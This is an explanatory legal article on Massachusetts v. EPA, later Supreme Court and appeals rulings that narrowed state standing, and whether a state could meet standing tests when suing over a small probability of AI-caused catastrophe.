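# Massachusetts v. EPA and State Lawsuits over AI Catastrophic Risk

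## What did Massachusetts v. EPA decide about a state's right to sue?

In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that a state could sue a federal agency over climate change. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and Massachusetts argued that the refusal was causing it to lose coastline. The harm was gradual, nearly everyone on earth shared it, and American car rules could at most slow it. US federal courts usually dismiss complaints about this kind of harm before considering their substance.

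AI catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or comparable damage through misuse or loss of human control, has some of the same features. A state suing the federal government or an AI company over this risk would probably start from the 2007 ruling. There is little direct evidence of how such a suit would go. Courts have dismissed some suits by private plaintiffs, a few legal scholars have written on the subject, and states have sued over AI harms that have already happened. Most of the answer therefore has to come from older cases about other dangers.

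### Standing and its three requirements

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to real "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court derives from those words a doctrine called standing: the right to bring a case in court, which depends on the plaintiff having a personal stake in the outcome. The usual statement of the test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A plaintiff has to show:

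- injury in fact: a concrete harm to this plaintiff that has happened or is imminent;
- traceability: a fair link between that harm and what the defendant did;
- redressability: a likelihood, more than speculation, that a ruling for the plaintiff would prevent, reduce or compensate the harm.

*Lujan* shows how strictly a court can apply this. Conservation groups objected to a rule that freed federal agencies from checking whether projects they funded abroad would harm endangered species. Two members swore that they had visited the habitats of the Nile crocodile in Egypt and the Asian elephant in Sri Lanka, and that they meant to go back. Neither had a date or a plan, and the Court held that "some day" intentions did not amount to an imminent injury. Four justices also found that the groups had not shown redressability, because the American agency supplied less than 10 per cent of the money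 for the Sri Lankan project and nobody had shown that the project would stop, or do less damage, without it.

A plaintiff suing over a harm that everyone shares can have difficulty meeting this test for two reasons. First, the injury must affect the plaintiff "in a personal and individual way". A citizen who wants the government to obey the law, and would benefit from winning no more than anyone else, has only a general grievance to take to Congress or the President. Second, if the plaintiff complains that the government failed to regulate somebody else, the harm depends on what third parties choose to do, and the Court warned that standing is then "substantially more difficult" to establish. Climate change raises both problems because it harms the whole world, and carmakers, drivers and foreign governments all contribute to it.

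### The road to the Supreme Court

No state took part at first. On 20 October 1999, 19 private organisations, including Greenpeace USA and several solar-energy associations, petitioned EPA to regulate four greenhouse gases from new motor vehicles. They relied on section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act. That section requires the EPA Administrator to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the Administrator's judgment, contributes to pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

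EPA collected more than 50,000 comments and denied the petition on 8 September 2003. It said that the Act gave it no authority to issue regulations to address climate change, and that regulation would be unwise even if it had the authority. It argued that scientists had not "unequivocally established" the link between greenhouse gases and the observed warming. It also said that rules for cars alone would be piecemeal and might make it harder for the President to persuade developing countries to cut their emissions.

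Massachusetts and eleven other states joined the challenge to this refusal in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Ten states supported EPA. The challengers filed two volumes of sworn declarations from scientists, engineers, state officials and homeowners. The three judges each wrote a separate opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2005).

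Judge Randolph did not decide standing because he thought the question overlapped heavily with EPA's reasons for not regulating. He assumed that EPA had the authority to regulate and upheld its refusal as a permissible policy judgment. Judge Sentelle would have dismissed the case. He reasoned that global warming was "harmful to humanity at large", that the petitioners were segments of humanity, and that their remedy lay with the elected branches. He joined Randolph's judgment only so that the court would have one. Judge Tatel dissented and found that Massachusetts had standing because it was losing land within its borders. Maine might lose coastline and New Mexico some of its water, but Tatel treated these as different injuries from a single cause. This approach of dividing a global harm into local ones later won the case.

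When the D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case in December 2005, Tatel noted that the split decision set no precedent. On 2 March 2006, the challengers asked the Supreme Court to review the case, according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition*. The Court ruled on 2 April 2007.

### How the majority found standing

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the majority opinion, which Justices Kennedy, Souter, Ginsburg and Breyer joined. A case can go ahead if a single petitioner has standing, so he focused on Massachusetts.

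Stevens started with the Clean Air Act, which lets a party challenge EPA's refusal to make a rule. This is a procedural right, meaning a statutory right to demand that an agency follow a process or reconsider a decision. Under a footnote in *Lujan*, a person who uses such a right to protect a concrete interest need not meet all the normal standards for redressability and immediacy. It is enough, he wrote, if there is "some possibility" that the ruling will prompt the agency to reconsider. Massachusetts therefore did not have to prove that EPA would eventually regulate.

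Stevens also borrowed from Justice Kennedy's separate opinion in the 1992 case, which said that Congress can define injuries and chains of causation that courts would not otherwise have recognised. The limits of this power are unsettled. Seidenfeld and Akre's *Standing in the Wake of Statutes* explains the footnote and Kennedy's opinion on the grounds that Congress can assess better than judges how grave a harm is likely to be and how a breach of the law would lead to it. If this explanation is right, courts relax the test in deference to Congress's judgment, and a plaintiff without a statute to rely on cannot expect the relaxed test.

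States "are not normal litigants", Stevens wrote, relying on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Company* (1907). Georgia had sued copper companies because sulphur dioxide from their works across the border was killing forests, orchards and crops in five Georgia counties. The state owned very little of the land, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes called the damage to Georgia as an owner "merely a makeweight". He granted an injunction anyway because a state has an interest of its own "in all the earth and air within its domain". Holmes reasoned that when the states joined the union, they gave up the power to stop outside nuisances by force but did not agree to put up with whatever their neighbours did, so they could sue instead.

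Holmes called Georgia a "quasi-sovereign". A quasi-sovereign interest is a state's own interest in its land, air and people's welfare, separate from its interest as a property owner and from any one resident's claim. In *Securing Sovereign State Standing* (2011), the law professor Katherine Mims Crocker distinguishes quasi-sovereign interests from the proprietary and sovereign interests that a state can also sue over. She says quasi-sovereign interests derive from the collective welfare of the citizens. They are the usual basis for a suit *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"), which a state brings on behalf of its residents as a whole. Puerto Rico brought such a suit, accusing employers of discriminating against Puerto Rican workers in breach of federal law, and the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether it had standing in *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982).

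Stevens then applied Holmes's bargain to Massachusetts. The state "cannot invade Rhode Island" to make its neighbour pollute less. It has no power to agree a climate treaty with China or India, and federal law may override its own rules for cars. Those powers now belong to the federal government, and Congress had ordered EPA to protect Massachusetts, among others, from dangerous air pollution. Because the state had both the procedural right and the quasi-sovereign interest, it was "entitled to special solicitude in our standing analysis". Stevens did not define the phrase. Crocker (2024) writes in *Not-So-Special Solicitude* that it presumably means some sort of preferential treatment.

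With that in place, he went through the three requirements.

Stevens found injury in fact in the state's loss of coastal land. According to declarations that EPA had not challenged, warming had raised global sea levels by 10 to 20 centimetres over the 20th century, and the sea had begun to take Massachusetts land. The state owned a good deal of the coastal property, including about 53 parks, beaches, reservations and wildlife sanctuaries, as well as roads, sea walls and pumping stations. One official expected a significant fraction of the coastal property to be lost or to flood periodically, and repairs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Massachusetts had therefore suffered a particular injury "in its capacity as a landowner". The harm was concrete, so it counted even though many others shared it.

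On traceability, EPA accepted that human emissions cause warming but argued that its refusal to regulate added too little to matter. Stevens answered that agencies deal with large problems in small steps, and that a rule against challenging small steps would defeat most suits over regulation. He also thought that this step was not small. US transport emitted more than 1.7 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6 per cent of the world total, and on its own would have ranked third among the world's emitters, behind the European Union and China. He concluded that these emissions contributed meaningfully to warming, and that a contribution was enough to establish traceability.

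The Court treated redressability the same way. New standards would not reverse global warming, but slowing it would count as relief. This was true even if Chinese and Indian emissions grew, because a cut in the United States would still leave the world total lower than it would otherwise have been. Stevens also cited EPA's own voluntary programmes as evidence against it, since the agency was unlikely to have run them if it believed that cutting emissions achieved nothing. He concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real", and a footnote cited appeals-court rulings that the more drastic the harm, the smaller the increase in its probability needed to establish standing.

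### The dissent

Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito, dissented and rejected the majority's reasoning at each step. He did not dispute that warming might be a crisis, but he thought it was a matter for Congress and the President.

Roberts first objected to special solicitude. The provision that Massachusetts used treats states and private parties alike, while another part of the same Act gives states their own right to petition, which shows that Congress could favour states when it wanted to. Roberts read *Tennessee Copper* as a case about remedies. Georgia could get an injunction where a private landowner might have had to accept money, but nobody doubted that the landowners could sue. He added that a quasi-sovereign interest is an extra requirement in a *parens patriae* suit and cannot replace an ordinary injury. In *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923), the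 Court had said that a state may not represent its citizens against the federal government, which represents them itself.

Stevens replied in a footnote that *Mellon* bars a state from shielding its citizens from a federal statute, while Massachusetts wanted one applied. He also noted that a leading textbook on the federal courts treats the 1907 case as being about standing. His reply on *Mellon* is a serious one, but Roberts seems to have the better reading of the 1907 case. In a separate opinion in that case, Justice Harlan complained that Holmes was giving Georgia an injunction on easier terms than a private party would get, which is a complaint about remedies rather than standing. As Roberts observed, no brief from the challengers or their outside supporters had cited the case, and neither had any of the three judges below.

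Roberts examined the declarations offered as evidence of injury. One predicted that the sea would rise 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100. The model used to map the land at risk had an average error of about 30 centimetres and a maximum error of 70, so the error could be as large as the rise. Another declaration identified sinking land as a significant cause of the rising water around Boston. Roberts also wrote that a time horizon of a century made the imminence requirement "utterly toothless". Stevens answered that the state did not need to survey the exact land it would lose, and that only the dissenters disputed that the seas were rising and would take some of it. This answer depends heavily on EPA's decision not to contest the evidence. A court would have a harder decision if the defendant disputed the science.

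Roberts also challenged the 6 per cent figure, which covered only carbon dioxide. US vehicles produced about 4 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, and since the statute reached only new vehicles, the rules that Massachusetts wanted could affect only a fraction of that. He argued that the link between this fraction and the loss of Massachusetts coastline also depended on cloud cover, ocean circulation, economic growth and many other factors.

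Roberts's strongest argument in dissent concerned redressability. About 80 per cent of emissions came from outside the United States. The injury was lost land, so the state had to show that car standards would probably save land, and the majority had shown only that they would reduce emissions. He summarized the majority's reasoning as "Every little bit helps, so Massachusetts can sue over any little bit". Stevens cited a precedent that relief may be partial, but he never said how much coast the standards would save. His conclusion therefore relies heavily on the relaxed test for procedural rights, under which Massachusetts had to show only that EPA might reconsider.

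The underlying disagreement was about who may sue over a harm that falls on everyone. Roberts compared the decision to a notorious 1973 case in which the Court let an environmental group challenge railway freight rates, on the theory that higher rates would discourage recycling and so increase litter in the parks its members used. But Stevens quoted the same case to argue that if shared injuries did not count, "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody".

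On the merits, the same five justices held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so EPA had the authority it had said it lacked. They also held that EPA could refuse to act only for reasons tied to the statute. This left the agency to decide whether the gases endanger health or welfare, the finding at the centre of a new dispute in 2026. The D.C. Circuit then vacated the 2003 refusal and sent the petition back to EPA in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007).

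### Which part of the reasoning was necessary?

Massachusetts had a statute that let it challenge EPA, it was a state, and it owned land that was being lost to the sea. Stevens never said which of these it needed in order to sue, and his wording supports more than one reading.

The Court bases special solicitude on the procedural right and the quasi-sovereign interest together, as though a state needed both. It first says that the state's ownership of land "only reinforces" its stake, but a few pages later it treats the loss of that land as the injury itself, a shift Roberts noticed. Any owner of a beach house has the same kind of interest in not losing it, so it is hard to see what being a state adds. Holmes had done the reverse in 1907, when he set aside Georgia's own land and relied on its quasi-sovereign interest.

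Some evidence also suggests that special solicitude made no difference. Stevens wrote that Massachusetts had satisfied "the most demanding standards of the adversarial process", which suggests he thought it would have passed the ordinary test. Tatel had found in the D.C. Circuit that it did, applying the usual requirements of injury, causation and redressability. Roberts, however, could see no role for the new doctrine except as an implicit admission that the state failed the ordinary test.

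If all three grounds are necessary, the decision doesn't help a state that has a threatened coast but no statute to invoke. If owning the land was enough, a private owner of the same beach could have brought the case, and Roberts was wrong to take comfort that special solicitude would at least limit the diluted standing requirements to states.

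## How have courts narrowed state standing since 2007?

The Supreme Court has never overruled *Massachusetts v. EPA*, but it has never relied on special solicitude in a later case. Crocker reviewed the Court's rulings on state standing from 2007 to 2024 and found only two later majority opinions that mention the phrase. A 2015 opinion cited it in passing in a dispute over an Arizona redistricting commission, and a 2024 opinion explained why a private plaintiff could not benefit from special solicitude.

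The phrase "special solicitude" could mean that courts apply the ordinary standing requirements more leniently to states, or that states may sue over injuries a private party cannot claim, such as harm to their residents' welfare. Crocker found little sign of either. In 2019, for example, eighteen states challenged a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. All nine Justices agreed that they could sue, but on the basis of an ordinary financial loss: several states would lose federal money if the census missed as few as 2 per cent of noncitizen households. States lost on standing in 2020, when they sued over the apportionment of seats in Congress, and again in 2021, when they challenged the Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy health insurance.

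### When the federal government declines to act

In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana, like Massachusetts, challenged the federal government's failure to act. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security had told immigration officers to prioritize arresting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and people who had recently entered unlawfully. The states argued that two statutes required the department to arrest many more people, and that its failure to do so was costing them money for prisons, healthcare and schools. The Supreme Court did not overturn the trial court's finding that these costs were real, but eight Justices voted to dismiss the case.

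Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight, agreed that losing money is an injury. But he held that the injury must also be one that courts have traditionally remedied, and the states could cite no case in which a court had ordered the executive to make more arrests. He relied on a 1973 ruling that a person has no legal interest in whether someone else is prosecuted. He added that the Constitution leaves enforcement priorities to the executive, and that judges have no good standard for deciding how a department with limited resources should set them.

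Two of Kavanaugh's footnotes matter to states with different complaints. In one, he observed that federal policies often have indirect effects on state revenue and spending, and that a state's claim to standing "can become more attenuated" when it depends only on such effects. He thus treated the plaintiff's being a state as a reason for caution, whereas the Court had counted it in the plaintiff's favour in 2007.

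In the other footnote, Kavanaugh wrote that *Massachusetts v. EPA*, which the states had cited, did not control the case, "putting aside any disagreements that some may have" with that decision. The 2007 case concerned the denial of a rulemaking petition that a statute authorised, while Texas was challenging a decision about enforcement. *Proper Parties, Proper Relief*, by the law professors William Baude and Samuel Bray (2023), calls this a sharp limitation of the precedent. It is, but the precedent still applies to its own facts, so a state can still petition an agency for a rule under a statute that lets it challenge a refusal in court.

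Kavanaugh also said the result might be different if Congress expressly authorised certain plaintiffs to sue over weak enforcement, or if the executive abandoned its duties under a statute altogether. He did not decide either question.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Barrett, thought that the states had proved an injury but not redressability, because Congress had barred the lower courts from issuing the injunction the states needed. He also doubted the majority's argument that the executive coerces nobody when it declines to make an arrest, and asked how Massachusetts could have sued over a decision not to regulate if coercion matters so much. He thought the Court had overlooked this problem in 2007 partly because of special solicitude, and he suggested that lower courts "should just leave that idea on the shelf". Justice Alito, the only dissenter, asked whether the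 2007 decision had been "quietly interred".

Commentators drew similar conclusions within weeks. The Regulatory Review's *Standing and Vacatur in U.S v. Texas* (2023) raised the possibility of the doctrine's "eclipse, or even demise", and Legal Planet's *State Government Standing and Environmental Law* (2023) described it as "on the wane". But only three Justices signed Gorsuch's opinion, and *Massachusetts v. EPA* still binds lower courts.

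### When a state sues for its residents

In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Court strengthened *Massachusetts v. Mellon*, the 1923 ruling against states suing the federal government on behalf of their citizens. Justice Stevens had read *Mellon* narrowly in *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

Texas and several individuals had challenged the Indian Child Welfare Act, a federal law that sets preferences for placing Native American children in foster and adoptive homes. Texas argued that the preferences discriminated by race. As Crocker recounts, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that a state has no equal protection rights of its own and cannot assert its citizens' rights against the federal government.

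Texas also claimed injuries of its own. It said the Act made it break a promise to its citizens to run colour-blind custody proceedings. Barrett replied that, on this theory, a state could challenge any federal law it helps to enforce. Texas also cited its spending on records, notices and expert witnesses, but she found that the placement preferences did not cause these costs. No opinion in the case mentioned special solicitude.

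Texas did have standing to argue that the Act unconstitutionally forced state agencies and courts to carry out a federal programme, though it lost that argument on the merits. Crocker thinks this is the only time since 2007 that the Court has expressly let a state sue over something other than its money or property.

She also argues that Stevens misread *Mellon*. He quoted a passage saying that the 1923 case involved no quasi-sovereign rights "actually invaded or threatened", and inferred that a state could sue when such rights were at stake. But the passage dealt with the injuries that Massachusetts claimed in its own right. The 1923 Court asked afterwards whether the state could sue on behalf of its citizens, and it answered no. If Crocker is right, a state can still sue the federal government over its own lost land or money, but *Mellon* blocks suits that rest only on a quasi-sovereign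 interest, the interest that Stevens used to justify special solicitude.

Myers and Smith (2024) argue in *"Special Solicitude" or "Special Hostility?"* that a state should be able to sue on behalf of its residents when the federal government neglects a duty under federal law to protect their health or welfare. They report that some courts have allowed such suits. Myers works for the attorney general of New York and Smith for the attorney general of Massachusetts, and both offices bring these cases. Their distinction between enforcing a federal statute and resisting one comes from Stevens's footnote. *Brackeen* did not reject it, since Texas was resisting a statute, but the Court has shown no interest in building on the distinction.

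The Court applied *Mellon* again in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to suppress posts on subjects such as Covid-19 treatments. The states first complained that the platforms had restricted their officials. Their one example was a state representative on Facebook, and Barrett found no evidence that federal pressure had caused that restriction. The states also claimed an interest in hearing from their citizens online, but they named no speaker or topic they had been unable to follow. Barrett described their attempt to sue on their citizens' behalf as a thinly veiled way around *Mellon*.

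Special solicitude came up only in connection with Jill Hines, the individual plaintiff with the strongest claim. Alito, who dissented as he had in 2007, cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* to argue that a ruling need only reduce a plaintiff's risk of harm to some extent. Barrett replied that Hines could not rely on the 2007 decision because the Court had applied a looser test of redressability for a state. Her reply is hard to reconcile with the view that Massachusetts would have passed the ordinary test anyway. It also implies that special solicitude still exists, although the Court gave none to Missouri or Louisiana.

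### When the injury is money

A year earlier, Missouri had established standing in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), in which six states challenged President Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. Chief Justice Roberts found that the plan would cost the Missouri Higher Education Loan Authority, a public corporation that services student loans, $44 million a year in fees. He treated the authority as part of the state, so he counted its loss as Missouri's. The three dissenters accepted that the loss was real but thought it belonged to the authority, which could have sued for itself.

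The states also claimed a quasi-sovereign interest in education funding, but the majority did not address it. The states' brief did not cite *Massachusetts v. EPA*, according to *Arguments for Standing in the Student Loan Cases*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post by a law professor who had filed a brief against them. Crocker notes that only the dissent mentioned the case, using Roberts's words from 2007 against him.

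Courts have also read the standing requirements fairly generously for private companies. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged EPA's decision to let California set its own emission rules for cars. The rules applied to carmakers, who might have kept making electric cars without them. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that the producers could sue, because lower fuel sales were a predictable effect of the rules and removing the rules would probably restore at least some sales. The producers did not need evidence from the carmakers about what they would do if the rules were removed.

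Roberts joined that majority, although its reasoning resembles what he had attacked in 2007. The harm depended on the choices of third parties, and a small improvement was enough for redressability. But the causal chain was much shorter. It is easy to predict how a rule that favours electric cars will affect demand for petrol, and the producers were already losing sales, whereas much of the harm Massachusetts claimed was from future sea-level rise. The decision should help a state that can show how a market will respond to a federal rule, but it does less for a plaintiff whose injury depends on unprecedented events.

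### What the appeals courts have done

Lower courts cannot ignore *Massachusetts v. EPA* as easily as the Supreme Court can. Crocker searched a legal database for all federal appeals decisions from April 2007 to June 2023 that mentioned "special solicitude" in connection with state standing. She found 62 decisions, with 65 opinions that used the phrase. In 15 of those opinions, the judges were deciding another question, which left 50.

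In 21 of the 50, the judges rejected standing or argued for rejecting it, so special solicitude cannot have been decisive in those. North Carolina lost one such case in 2009, a challenge to EPA's decision to release Georgia from certain ozone rules. Georgia could have met those rules with emission credits, so restoring the rules would not have made the air cleaner.

The judges in the other 29 opinions favoured standing. In nine of them, the judges stated that the state did not need special solicitude. In 16 more, Crocker found that another rule settled the matter, often because a private plaintiff in the same case had standing and one plaintiff is enough. In the remaining four, she thinks the states' claims may well have been strong enough under the ordinary standing rules. Three of those four came from the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas. In one dispute there, Texas challenged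 an Obama administration plan to shield some immigrant parents from deportation. The plan would have made those parents eligible for state-subsidised driving licences, costing Texas several million dollars.

Crocker concludes that special solicitude rarely if ever decides a case. Her survey gives good support for the narrower point that a state cannot rely on it. It is harder to tell from published opinions whether it has ever influenced a judge, and Crocker acknowledges that her method does not fully capture a looser, "vibey" effect. She also left out nearly all cases in which judges never used the phrase "special solicitude."

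Myers and Smith looked only at environmental suits against the federal government but included trial courts. They found 42 decisions that considered how the 2007 ruling applied to a state's standing, and courts found standing in 24. Twenty of the decisions relied on financial or property losses, including the cost of extra regulation that a federal decision forced on the state. Only a few relied on quasi-sovereign interests and special solicitude without any such loss. These cases are the best evidence against Crocker's conclusion, but Myers and Smith agree that special solicitude has rarely been the deciding factor.

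Their review also shows that, of the grounds Stevens gave for standing in 2007, the state's ownership of land has mattered most in practice. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit let New York challenge EPA guidance that loosened restrictions on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of potent greenhouse gases, because further warming threatened the state's coastal land. In 2023 the same court let states challenge EPA's emission standards for aircraft, citing the threat to the coast of Massachusetts. When states have lost, judges have often pointed out that the states, unlike Massachusetts, had not shown damage to land they owned.

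### Should the Court abandon the doctrine?

Baude and Bray argue that a federal court should act only when the proper party asks for a proper remedy. A state contains so many people, places and activities that almost any important federal policy will cost it something. If such costs are enough for standing, a state can challenge nearly everything the federal government does. They call this the "state-as-a-super-big-person problem" and conclude that courts should be more sceptical of injuries claimed by states than of other injuries.

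They also worry that coalitions of states led by the President's opponents choose friendly judges, who block policies nationwide before any trial. They count 58 suits by Republican attorneys general against the Obama administration, 155 by Democratic ones against the first Trump administration, and 59 by Republicans against the Biden administration by late 2023. They also object to the remedy in the student loan case, arguing that paying the Missouri loan authority for its lost fees might have cured its injury without stopping a programme for 43 million people. The Supreme Court has since curbed nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which addresses part of this complaint.

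Joshua Perry, the solicitor general of Connecticut, disputed their history in *What Happened to Traceability?* (2024). He used a different measure, suits brought by groups of states, and counted 76 during George W. Bush's eight years in office and 80 during Obama's. The number fell after the 2007 ruling, from 41 in Bush's second term to 25 in Obama's first. It began to rise sharply late in the Obama years and continued to rise under Trump. Perry added that the Fifth Circuit was the only appeals court that regularly used special solicitude to help states. He blamed judges who were eager to reach certain issues and bent the rules for private plaintiffs as readily as for states. Among other remedies, he proposed assigning judges at random in cases with national effects.

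Perry's argument about causes is stronger. The timing does not fit the theory that the 2007 ruling produced the surge, and Baude and Bray concede that the ruling may not have been the most important cause. Crocker's survey also suggests that dropping special solicitude would change few results, though she too wants the Court to renounce it because she finds no good legal basis for it. The concern about the size of states is harder to answer because it applies to any suit based on indirect costs to a state budget, whether or not a judge mentions special solicitude. Kavanaugh's footnote in *United States v. Texas* shows that a majority of the Court shares this concern to some degree.

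### The endangerment finding returns to court

After losing in 2007, EPA reconsidered the question it had avoided, and in 2009 it found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for its emission standards for cars. EPA repealed the finding in February 2026. Twenty-four states filed a petition on 19 March 2026 challenging the repeal.

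If EPA contests their standing, the states will be in a better position than Massachusetts was in some respects. Massachusetts wanted a rule that EPA might never have written, whereas setting aside the repeal would restore a finding that EPA had already made. The states are also challenging a formal change in regulation, so the ruling on arrests in *United States v. Texas* does not directly apply. *Mellon* should not bar a suit by a coastal state that bases its standing on damage to its own land. The states would still have to show that carmakers will sell cars that pollute more without federal standards, but the Court accepted that kind of market prediction from the fuel producers in 2025.

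Redressability is still the weak point in state standing, for the reasons Chief Justice Roberts gave in his 2007 dissent. Lower courts must follow the majority's response to those arguments, but the Supreme Court can reconsider it, and all five Justices in that majority have left the Court.

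## When does a small chance of catastrophe count as an injury?

Massachusetts was already losing coastline when it sued, but a state suing over AI catastrophic risk would have to claim a probabilistic injury, meaning an increased chance of future damage. Federal courts accept some of these claims and reject others, and they use several tests to decide.

### "Certainly impending" or "substantial risk"

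The Supreme Court set out two of these tests in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Congress had passed a law making it easier for the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, journalists and activists sued the day it was enacted. They said the government would probably intercept their conversations with foreign contacts, and that they were already paying to keep those conversations private.

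They lost five to four. Justice Alito's majority opinion held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that this one depended on decisions that officials and a special surveillance court had yet to make. It also held that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that was not certainly impending.

In a footnote, though, Alito conceded that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. In 2010, for instance, it had let growers of conventional alfalfa challenge the deregulation of a genetically engineered variety. They faced a substantial risk that its genes would spread to their fields, and they had to pay for testing even if this never happened. Alito thought the *Clapper* plaintiffs failed this test too. A year after *Clapper*, as Sand (2015) notes in *Standing Uncertainty*, the Court described the two tests as alternatives,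 so a plaintiff now needs to meet only one.

The Court has not attached a number to either phrase. Gallagher, in *Environmental Law, Clapper v. Amnesty International USA, and the Vagaries of Injury-in-Fact*, argues that "certainly impending" cannot require anything close to a 50 per cent chance, because appeals courts regularly accept much smaller risks to health and the environment. On his reading, the *Clapper* plaintiffs lost because they could not link themselves to any actual surveillance and because their injury depended on too many other people's decisions. Gallagher was the legal director of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that often has to prove standing, but the appeals court decisions support him on the size of the risk. His reading is less helpful for AI, where a catastrophe would usually depend on the later choices of developers, users or criminals.

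### The sliding scale and its critics

The most favourable test for a state comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996). People who lived near a national forest or used it objected to a Forest Service decision to limit logging, which they said raised the risk of a catastrophic wildfire. The court held that even a small probability of such a severe harm was enough to count as an injury. Under this test, a plaintiff can show a smaller increase in probability when the harm is more severe.

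Justice Stevens cited this ruling, among others, with approval in his 2007 footnote. But he had already found that Massachusetts was losing land, so he did not need the sliding scale to reach his result.

Ten years after the wildfire case, the D.C. Circuit estimated the size of such a risk in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that EPA was allowing too much use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The court at first dismissed the case. It put a person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 21 million, which it considered too small to count as an injury. *Substance or Illusion* (Leiter 2009) reports that the court also calculated that the group could expect to wait about 12,000 years for the first death among its members, even if they were all immortal.

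The judges withdrew that opinion after EPA supplied better figures. EPA now estimated the lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer at 1 in 129,000, and the industry estimated it at 1 in 200,000. The court held that either risk was enough to count as an injury. It did not decide whether any measurable increase in risk would be enough.

The same court became much more sceptical in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a challenge to a federal standard for the dashboard lights that warn of underinflated tyres. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said that the standard was too weak and that its 130,000 members would have more accidents as a result. The panel, which included the future Justice Kavanaugh, required a plaintiff to show both of the following:

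- a substantial increase in the risk of harm;
- a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included.

The judges rejected the idea that an increase in risk is an injury in itself, and they wanted a "very strict understanding" of what counts as substantial. They worried that otherwise "virtually any citizen" could challenge virtually anything an agency did, because some other policy would always have been slightly safer.

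Public Citizen responded with an estimate that the weaker standard raised its members' lifetime risk of death by between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000, more than the cancer risk the court had accepted as an injury in 2006. The court still dismissed the case in 2008 because the estimate counted the benefits of the stricter standard but none of its costs. Judge Sentelle, who had voted to dismiss Massachusetts's climate case in 2005, wanted the court to stop accepting probabilistic harm as an injury altogether. Sturkie and Logan (2008), in *Further Developments in the D.C. Circuit's Article III Standing Analysis*, point out that the court was harder on consumer safety claims than on environmental ones. The court had even suggested that increased risk could never be enough outside environmental disputes. A state suing over AI risk would therefore have to persuade the court to treat its claim more like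 an environmental claim than a consumer safety claim.

### A worked example

A hypothetical state has 7 million residents and faces a 1.0 per cent chance, over ten years, of a catastrophe that would kill them all. A federal rule would cut the chance to 0.9 per cent. This would reduce the expected number of deaths by 7,000, from 70,000 to 63,000, and each resident's risk of death by 1 in 1,000.

If "certainly impending" means what it appears to mean, the state fails that test, since there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing will happen. Under "substantial risk", the result depends on whether the size of the harm counts as well as its likelihood. A 1 per cent chance is probably too low by itself, but an expected 70,000 deaths is plainly substantial. The state also passes the *Mountain States* test, because it is hard to imagine a more drastic harm and the rule would make it less likely.

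*Public Citizen* is the hardest to apply. The reduction of 1 in 1,000 is 129 times the cancer risk EPA estimated in 2006, and it concerns death rather than a nonfatal illness. If a court used that cancer case as its benchmark, the state would probably satisfy both parts of the test. But a judge who took the "very strict understanding" seriously could hold that a 1 per cent chance of harm is not a substantial probability, and no precedent clearly rules that out.

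The cancer risk also differs from the hypothetical catastrophe because it is almost certain to harm someone. At EPA's figure of 1 in 129,000, about 54 people in a state of 7 million would develop skin cancer because of the rule, though nobody could name them in advance. In the catastrophe, either everyone dies or, far more likely, nobody does. The expected number of deaths is the same for 7,000 near-certain deaths as for a 0.1 per cent chance of 7 million deaths, but a judge looking for an imminent injury may not treat the two as equal.

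If the state sues the federal government, *Mellon* adds a further problem, because the loss of 7,000 lives is an injury to residents, not to the state itself. The state would have to repeat the calculation for its own property, revenue or spending.

### Should courts use expected value?

Sand argues that a small chance of catastrophe should count as an injury, at least in some cases. He thinks the "substantial risk" test is best understood as a test of expected value, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. He cites Judge Richard Posner, who wrote in 2014 that a 10 per cent chance of $1,000 is worth $100, which is "real even though not certain".

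Sand limits the proposal to costs, such as the alfalfa growers' testing, that plaintiffs bear now because they fear a later harm. A state that had paid to protect its hospitals or power grid against AI-enabled attacks might qualify. Law professor Jonathan Nash had earlier proposed a broader rule, under which any injury with a positive expected value would support standing.

The objection to Nash's version is that it would let almost anyone sue. If the feared harm is large enough, the expected loss is considerable at almost any probability. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people is eight expected deaths, and there would rarely be firm evidence that the true chance was lower. States would gain the most, because they could multiply every small risk by their whole population. This is an extreme form of Baude and Bray's worry about the size of states.

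Leiter, who opposes any minimum level of risk for standing, replies that a threshold is a poor way to pick out the cases worth hearing. It blocks suits over small risks even when the agency has measured them and many people bear them. She thinks Congress is better placed than judges to decide whether imposing a tiny risk should count as a legal injury.

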